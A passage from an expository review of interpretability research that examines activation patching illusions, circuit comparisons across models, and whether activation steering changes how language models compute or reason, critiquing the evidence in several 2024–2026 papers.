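Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that outputs its own input. For input $x$, the units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$. The third unit passes the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

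Suppose we patch from $x = 6$ into $x = 2$ along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden values change from $(2, 0, 2)$ to $(4, 2, 2)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 2 = 6$. We would see the same output if this direction carried the input, but the third unit carries it, and the patch left that unit unchanged. The difference in the first unit between the two inputs has switched on the second unit, which is normally dormant.

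Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. With distributed alignment search, they found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to carry the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed little. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% would leave no preference on average, and a larger reduction would mean that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

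| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part the next matrix ignores | 127.5% | 63.1% |

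If the direction had been part of the normal mechanism, patching the whole layer should have had at least as much effect as patching that direction alone. Most of the direction's effect also disappeared when the researchers removed the part of it that can't affect the layer's output. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check. The illusion can easily arise in MLP layers because many of their hidden dimensions have no effect on the output, at least 2,304 of the 3,072 in this layer.

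The distinction isn't always clear. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the toy network's hidden units can make the illusory direction look like the real one and the other two directions look disconnected and dormant. A similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix activations from different components, so it would be harder to defend as a natural description.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, published a reply in 2024. According to Méloux and colleagues, they argued, among other things, that the explanations remain useful because they still allow researchers to predict and manipulate the model. Méloux and colleagues consider the dispute resolved once each side states what it wants from an explanation. Such explanations are enough for someone who only wants to change the model's answer, but someone who wants to know how the model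 normally arrives at its answer still has to rule out a dormant path.

The two sides have also moved closer. Atticus Geiger co-authored both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the original paper. But Sutter and colleagues, who cite both the original paper and the reply, still report the broader concern that such methods may add information instead of revealing what the network uses.

### Do two models share a circuit?

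If several circuits can explain one model, comparing circuits between models becomes difficult. Sheng and Fu (2026) studied this in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, using transformers with about 416 million weights that predict the next step of a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Some proofs need a single rule, such as proving "p and q" from a proof of p and a proof of q. Others combine rules, such as proving "(p and q) or r" from the same two proofs.

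They compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights had to be zero. For each model, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the extracted circuit, then compared the lists using the same overlap measure as Mondorf and colleagues. On prompts that both models solved, the overlap was 0.67, which looks like good evidence of a shared circuit.

But many heads were tied, and the program had broken ties by head number, so it tended to choose the same heads from both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, with the circuits and scores unchanged. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was 0.16, about the same as a random baseline.

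Other conclusions, such as whether better models have smaller circuits, depended on how the researchers extracted the circuit. They trained models with reinforcement learning after different kinds of earlier training, and the best ones had started with single rules and gradually moved on to combinations. These models used a smaller share of their components than the others in the most compact type of circuit, but the largest share in a circuit obtained by pruning under a strict limit on lost performance.

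Sheng and Fu also identified "bridge components", which belonged to a multi-rule circuit but to none of the matching single-rule circuits. When they removed all of these from the sparse model, accuracy on the five kinds of multi-rule proof fell from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, while accuracy on the matching single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or above. So at least some of these components seem to help combine rules, though much more for some proofs than for others.

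In a separate test, Sheng and Fu kept only the matching single-rule circuits, which also removed the bridge components, and the sparse model retained 92% of its multi-rule predictions. It retained 72% when they kept unrelated single-rule circuits and 33% when they kept random components. The two tests use different scoring and cover different training runs, so their results may not conflict, but together they make it hard to say how much the model depends on the bridge.

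It is also unclear how general these proof rules are, because the bridge components, whatever their role, work only within a very narrow range. Models trained in the same staged way solved about 96% of familiar problems, but fewer than 3% when the format changed and fewer than 1% when the proofs were deeper.

### Different circuits for the same computation

Low overlap can be as misleading as high overlap. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on one task, continuing a repeated sequence. For example, after "A B C D … A B C", the model should predict D. The researchers varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixture, and ran each extraction three times with different words.

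The extraction program removes a connection if replacing its signal with one from a corrupted prompt barely changes the output. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion weights, circuits from different bands overlapped by only 0.37 on average, but circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.39, so the low overlap between bands may not reflect separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

To see whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions and added the supposedly specialised ones, found in only one condition. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band of words the added connections came from and by almost as much, 73 points, on the other bands. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by 1 point.

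In every model except the smallest, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to reproduce nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. This shared core also contained most of the heads known for copying repeated sequences. In the largest model, all 25 heads that attended from the end of the prompt to the right answer appeared in all five conditions.

The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the rarer words scored 92% on common words, while circuits from common words scored 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for common words. They also exchanged activations between bands at the last position and found that the model almost always gave the predicted answer. This result is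 weaker evidence for a shared mechanism, because late in the network those activations may already contain the answer.

To check their method, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. Here the method did find circuits that differed in both structure and function, so it can detect two mechanisms, at least when they are as different as copying and recall.

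They also found that a common circuit test hides missing parts. If a circuit includes one connection from a head, many studies leave all of that head's outgoing connections in place. In the largest model, the common core's accuracy was 85 percentage points higher when tested this way than when only the selected connections were kept. A test that keeps whole heads can show that useful information passes through them, but not which of their connections matter.

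### Which claims about the rule circuits survive?

Tang and colleagues' best evidence holds even if other circuits would also fit. When they swapped two places in the Question-Broadcast Head, the Output Head's attention moved to the colour they had predicted. The subspace illusion is also unlikely to explain this result, because they exchanged position vectors that the model itself adds to its input, rather than training a direction to produce the effect.

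Removing any one of the six heads does little harm, so no single head has to belong to every circuit that works. The comparison of positions could happen in the RHS-Scanner Head or in an earlier MLP. This is the same ambiguity as in the XOR network, where the same variables could be in different places.

In Llama, removing a whole group of heads stopped the model from giving the right answer. Unless the removal damaged the model generally, every working circuit must include at least one head from that group. Yang and colleagues also patched whole heads and predicted an answer that was wrong for both prompts. This makes a dormant path a less likely explanation than it would be if they had patched a direction trained to change the output. The evidence that these heads influence the choice between the two tokens is therefore fairly strong.

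The claim that they carry an abstract role is less well supported, because role and position always coincide in the three-token prompts. More patching on those prompts can't separate the two, even if the patching score is high.

Wessel's experiment multiplies function vectors by 25, which may activate paths that examples normally leave dormant. This makes it more vulnerable to the subspace illusion than patching heads at their natural strength. Li and Webb's flip rates can't single out an algorithm, because a transformer and an MLP without attention both reached 100%.

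The claim that the small model's circuit resembles Llama's is the hardest to establish, because researchers must identify the right algorithm for both models. Matching heads won't settle it, since the two networks have different components. For each model, researchers would need to write down an alternative algorithm and find an exchange of activations for which it and the proposed algorithm would give different outputs, preferably with tokens and formats not used to find the circuits.

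## Does editing activations change how a language model reasons?

In the experiments that swapped two place tags, exchanged roles or added a function vector, the model gave its answer almost immediately after the edit. A changed answer is harder to interpret when the model reasons through several steps. For example, an edit might make a model answer "Sacramento" instead of "Austin" to the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The edit may have raised the score of the word "Sacramento" directly, or it may have replaced an intermediate value, Texas, with California, after which the model found the capital as usual. Other edits change how the model writes out its reasoning, for instance by making it note that Dallas is in Texas before it answers.

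A second question that depends on the same intermediate value helps to tell these effects apart:

| Effect of the edit | Capital of the state containing Dallas | Largest city in the state containing Dallas |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | Austin | Houston |
| Pushes out a word | Sacramento | Sacramento |
| Replaces Texas with California | Sacramento | Los Angeles |
| Changes only the written reasoning | Austin, after more or fewer steps | Houston, after more or fewer steps |

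Comparing the edit with a random vector of the same size can rule out mere disturbance as the explanation, but it can't distinguish pushing out a word (the table's second row) from replacing a state (the third row), because both depend on the vector's direction.

### Replacing Texas with California

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the Dallas question. Most neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many match a recognisable concept such as Texas. The researchers then traced how the features influenced one another on this prompt. They found a two-step route, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin, as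 well as a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin.

The trace describes the imitation, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the trace by editing the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave completions that weren't capitals. They also took the California features from a version of the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

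This is good evidence for an intermediate step, because the model produced the capital after the researchers supplied the state. It isn't conclusive, since the California features came from a prompt whose answer was also "Sacramento" and may have encoded part of that answer. Injecting them into a prompt that asks for a state's largest city would test this.

Some swaps, all to places that are not US states, needed a stronger injection. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into the circuit. They also caution that their examples are cases where the tracing method worked, and that it gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

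Another experiment by Lindsey and colleagues more clearly rules out the possibility that an edit directly makes the model output a word. The model completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features at the line break and activated one for "green", the probability of the final word changed. The same edit at any other token had no effect. If the edit acted directly on the output, it should have worked at least as well near the end of the line. The model seems to have stored a planned word at the line break and used it later, although the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems.

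### Editing a value with a known next step

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) designed a task in which they knew what every later step should do with an edited value. The model tracks a state made up of one of four regions and one of two phases, P or R. Each move changes the region. The phase depends on the order of the moves, so the same two moves in opposite orders can lead to the same region with different phases. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write down the region and phase after every move.

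They then changed the activation at the latest phase letter, in layer 12 of 28, without changing the letter itself:

$$z \leftarrow z + \Pi_U\big(\mu(\tilde{s}) - \mu(s)\big)$$

Here $z$ is the residual stream, $\mu(s)$ is its average in state $s$, and $\tilde{s}$ is the state with the same region but the other phase. $\Pi_U$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in 16 directions chosen to separate the two phases. If the written letter is P, the edited activation resembles the activation for an R.

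After an edit that sets the phase to R, the model should write R if the next move keeps the phase and P if it switches the phase. An edit that merely pushed the model towards writing R would produce R in both cases.

The task had two versions with different phase rules. The next phase followed the edited state 80% of the time in one version and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When Shih and colleagues kept the edited state but changed the move, the model favoured the phase required by the actual move over the one required by the alternative move, by 57 and 68 percentage points.

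The researchers also copied in activations from other runs where the model went on to write the opposite of the phase required here. If those activations had contained a finished answer, the model should have repeated it. Instead, it followed the current move 80% and 90% of the time. The basic result was stronger in Mistral-7B, at 93% and 94%.

When the first model wrote the whole sequence itself, the edit carried through to the final answer in 72% and 85% of cases in the two versions. These figures cover only sequences that were correct up to the edit, which were 46% of all sequences in one version and 77% in the other.

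The effect of the edit depended on the model's training. Shih and colleagues also tested the original model and one trained to write only the final state. A linear probe could read the phase perfectly at the edited token in both models, as expected, because that token is the phase letter. But after the edit, both models' predictions of the next phase were at chance, so the information was present but not usable in this way.

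The test is limited because the phase has only two values. Switching the current phase always switches the next one, so the edit only has to reverse the model's answer. A variable with more values would be a stricter test. Feucht and colleagues' patches between addition and calendar questions come closer to this, since the same sum produced 14 in one question and February in another.

### Steering vectors far larger than natural changes

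Shih and colleagues then asked whether function vectors also change a value that the model uses in its computation. In one version of the phase task, a function vector produced the intended next phase on 64% of new examples, compared with 80% for their own edit. But only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the 16 directions they had identified. Later layers may convert the vector into the same phase signal, but the vector doesn't produce that signal directly.

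They looked more closely at two ordinary language tasks, converting verbs from present to past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt had ten examples with shuffled answers, such as "dog → gato" and "cat → perro", and the edit had to restore the right answer to the final question. If a function vector recreates the state the model reaches with correct examples, then copying that state from a correct prompt into the same layer should restore the right answer. Adding the vector, scaled to the size of the natural difference between the correct and shuffled prompts, should restore it too.

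In the table, 0% means no improvement over the shuffled prompt, and 100% means the improvement from copying the correct prompt's activations at the last token into every remaining layer. This copying produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts.

| Edit at the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activations, all remaining layers | 100% | 100% |
| Correct activation, one layer | 1% | −2% |
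| Function vector, full size | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector, natural size | 1% | 2% |
| Another task's function vector, same full size | 67% | −3% |
| Random vector, same full size | 18% | −32% |

Both predictions failed. The vectors that worked were 77 times as large as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. Wessel likewise got the best results in Gemma by multiplying a function vector by 25.

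The table also shows that the choice of control matters. In Llama, only the right function vector worked, but in Qwen, a vector for the wrong task worked slightly better than the right one. A comparison with random vectors alone would not have shown this.

In another test, Shih and colleagues added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had turned it into a lasting representation of the task, the effect should have survived. The effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, by which point unrelated vectors could also affect the answer. They also asked the models to answer with arbitrary labels and swapped what the labels meant. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned meaning on 93% of pairs and Llama on 70%, but the effect of steering did not switch when the meanings were swapped.

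So the later layers respond to these vectors, but there is no sign that they use them as values in a computation. Shih and colleagues call this downstream control, to distinguish it from both an edit at the end of the network and a change of state. For the results in the table, they tested only one task and one layer in each model, and chose both because steering worked well there. Copying one activation also leaves the earlier tokens unchanged, so the model may represent the task across several positions or layers.

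### Edits that start written reasoning

Language models often do better on maths problems when the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) got much of this benefit without asking for such reasoning in the prompt. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a small number of active features, to compare the model's activations under a step-by-step prompt and a direct-answer prompt. They then gave the model the direct-answer prompt and strengthened one of the features that differed most, only while the model was producing its first token.

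The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, with the average number of tokens written in brackets.

| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt with edit | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |

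The edit is the same for every problem and ends after one token, so it can't supply any of the intermediate results. The simplest explanation is that it makes the model begin a worked solution. Each result the model writes then becomes part of its input, as in the small transformers that had to write down the string after every operation. The model reasons differently after the edit because it spreads the calculation over many tokens, but this doesn't show that the feature performs any of the calculation.

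He and colleagues argue that the feature reflects more than a style of writing. It was less active when they asked the model to restate the problem using words like "First" and "Therefore" without calculating anything. When they suppressed 25 such features in Qwen3-4B under the step-by-step prompt, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although the average answer grew from 421 to 479 tokens.

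On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the same model averaged 510 tokens under the step-by-step prompt with a standard deviation of only 12, so a length limit probably cut most answers short. If a similar limit applied to GSM8K, some of the suppressed answers may have been wrong only because they were too long to finish.

Truncation could also explain why five of the six models scored below the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA when prompted to reason step by step. He and colleagues found no consistent benefit from the edit on GPQA either, and suggest that these questions depend less on multi-step reasoning. They may be right, but the comparison is a poor test because of the unfinished answers.

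In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) triggered worked solutions without a step-by-step prompt. They asked for direct answers and sorted the questions by whether the model got them right. For each attention head, they took the difference between the two groups' average activations at the end of the prompt. They added this "correctness direction" to the eight heads that most favoured the first tokens of correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 66.8% to 83.7%, about the same as the 83.4% it reached with step-by-step prompting.

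In one problem, Mary gets 1 kg of milk from each of 15 sheep and 2 kg from each of another 15. The unedited model answered "15 kg". After the edit, it began its answer with "To", worked out both amounts and added them to get 45.

The controls show that both the heads and the direction matter. On MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems, Llama scored 40.8% without the edit and 45.0% with it. Using the same direction in eight random heads gave 41.1%, and using random directions of the same size in the chosen heads gave 39.7%. Reversing the direction on GSM8K reduced accuracy from 65.0% to 46.8%.

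These results still don't show that the direction represents correct reasoning. Correct answers often began with "To", while wrong answers tended to begin with a dollar sign. Llama sometimes wrote out its working even when asked not to, and those answers were probably right more often, so sorting answers by correctness may have isolated the tendency to show working. In Dutta and colleagues' layer comparison for Llama, the best heads were in the last of its 32 layers. No later layer uses their output, so the edit can affect the rest of the solution only through the words it makes the model choose, such as "To". Forcing the answer to begin with "To", without editing any activations, would show how much of the benefit comes from that word.

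### Longer and shorter reasoning

Reasoning models write long solutions, with many steps that check earlier work or try another approach. In *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) call these steps non-linear and identify them by words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". They trained a linear probe on each attention head of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to recognise these steps. After each step, they edited the activations of the 7% of heads with the most accurate probes, to discourage or encourage non-linear reasoning.

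On one problem, the unedited model took 17 steps. It took 12 when Zhang and colleagues edited its activations to discourage non-linear steps and 45 when they encouraged them. Its route also changed, but it reached the same correct answer each time. Some of the extra steps were evidently unnecessary for that problem, but a single example can't show that they are unnecessary in general. Across 100 problems, editing the 7% of heads with the least accurate probes left the number of steps largely unchanged, so the effect depends on the choice of heads.

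Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, measured the harm caused by removing statements of doubt from a model's reasoning. One network describes an activation in words, and another turns a description back into an activation. At points where the model was about to write such a statement, Vitenko rewrote the description to predict the next step of the solution instead. Vitenko then averaged the resulting changes in the rebuilt activations to get a vector to add at paragraph breaks.

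Small one-off edits shifted the model's output in line with the meaning of the rewritten text. Before an ordinary paragraph, an edit towards doubt raised the share of continuations that began by questioning the work from 8.8% to 35.1%, while a random vector of the same length gave 6.5%. Just before a "Wait", an edit towards continuing lowered that share from 96.5% to 74.2%, while a random vector gave 94.1%.

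Adding the averaged vector throughout the reasoning cut the number of tokens on GSM8K by 45.8% and reduced accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. Random vectors of equal strength did not shorten the output. Asking the model to be concise cut tokens by 34.9% with no clear change in accuracy. Much of the reduction is therefore possible without editing activations.

Steering reduced accuracy more on harder problems. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points on the hardest of the five levels in MATH-500, and by 3 to 7 points on competition problems in models of four sizes. Steering may have removed checks that caught real mistakes, though Vitenko notes that it could also have lowered accuracy in other ways.

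A separate experiment supports the idea that late checks can matter. Vitenko let the model reason until it had given the same answer four times in a row when asked. Returning that answer immediately was 13.7 points less accurate than letting the model continue. Further written reasoning can therefore improve accuracy even after the model seems to have settled on an answer, so an edit that changes the length of the reasoning may affect more than style.

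### When steering fails

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to control the moves of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, in a small grid world. The model has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, and it reasons in writing before choosing left, right, up or down. A non-linear probe on activations from roughly the last 12 tokens of the reasoning could predict fairly well how decided the model was.

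Editing the same activations gave little control over the model's choice of move. A steering vector for a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector of equal size. Replacing all the activations in the window with those from a case where the model preferred another move made it choose that other move in 20.8% of cases.

Changing the written reasoning worked much better. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence claiming that the model's second-choice move was correct. The model always switched to that move if it had given its eventual choice a probability below 70%, and switched 62.5% of the time if the probability was at least 95%. Adding a neutral sentence changed its preference only 9.6% of the time.

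Okcu and colleagues warn that the failed edits don't show that the model ignores the activations. They tested only certain layers, directions and parts of the activation, and they had no steering vector known to work in this model, so they couldn't check that their procedure could succeed. The probe also measured how decided the model was, not which move it preferred. Finally, the edits left the activations at all the earlier reasoning tokens unchanged, so the model could still read its original preference from those tokens.

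Huang and Qi (2026), in *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning*, found a different kind of failure in models that do part of their reasoning without words. These models feed an internal vector back in as the next input, here five times, before they start writing. Huang and Qi compared them with models that write out their reasoning, steering both to change the sentiment, political stance or truthfulness of the output.

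The strongest edit moved activations by a similar amount in two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, 11.9 standard deviations in the version that reasoned in words and 13.4 in the version that reasoned without them. But the preference for words expressing the target stance shifted only 1% to 5% as much in the version that reasoned without words. Steering for sentiment succeeded in 3% of that version's responses, compared with 46% for the version that reasoned in words.

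The gap was less consistent in Llama-2-7B, where the shift in the wordless model was 5% as large for political stance, 26% for sentiment and 57% for truthfulness. Linear directions in the activations still carried plenty of information about all three properties in both Llama models.

Huang and Qi propose that the effect gets lost when the model switches from internal vectors to words. They found that its predicted next words changed abruptly at the switch. This is limited evidence, because the model wasn't trained to predict words from its internal vectors, so those predictions may not mean much. The two kinds of model also have different weights. Changing a political stance doesn't test whether an edit can alter a step in a multi-step problem, so the experiment shows that the edit failed to control the output, but its effect on the reasoning is still unknown.

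### Why a successful vector need not reveal the mechanism

Even when steering works, there may be many other vectors that would have worked just as well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason. For a small steering strength $\alpha$, adding a vector $v$ changes the model's output scores by approximately $\alpha Jv$, where the matrix $J$ describes how each score responds to each number in the activation. If $v_0$ is a vector with $Jv_0 = 0$, then

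$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

and adding $v_0$ makes no difference to the output.

Suppose an activation has two numbers and the later layers use only the first. Adding the steering vector $(2, 0)$ or $(2, 5)$ then has the same effect. A researcher who found $(2, 5)$ by comparing polite and rude text might wrongly conclude that the model uses the second number to represent politeness. Circuit research has a similar problem, because several circuits can explain the same behaviour.

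The argument holds only where the linear approximation does, so it supports few conclusions about very large edits, such as the function vectors at 26 or 77 times natural size. The matrix $J$ also varies with the prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested whether different steering vectors can have similar effects on traits such as formality, politeness and truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They added random vectors perpendicular to the original steering vector and compared the outputs. The average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the 0.2 they treat as negligible. They also compared vectors built in two ways for each trait. The two vectors for sentiment in Llama pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.54, but their effects differed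 by only 0.19 standard deviations.

This is less surprising if the original vectors had little effect, because two vectors that barely change the output will also look equivalent. The random additions had a length of one, so if the original vector was much longer, the combined vector pointed in almost the same direction. Direction can still matter, since reversing the correctness direction in Dutta and colleagues' experiment turned a large gain into a large loss.

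Researchers don't always need to find the one correct vector, however. Many slightly different edits would probably have switched the phase in Shih and colleagues' task, and in one version a single direction was enough. They concluded that the model computes from the edited phase based on what happened when they changed the next move, and any of those edits that passed the same test would support the same conclusion.
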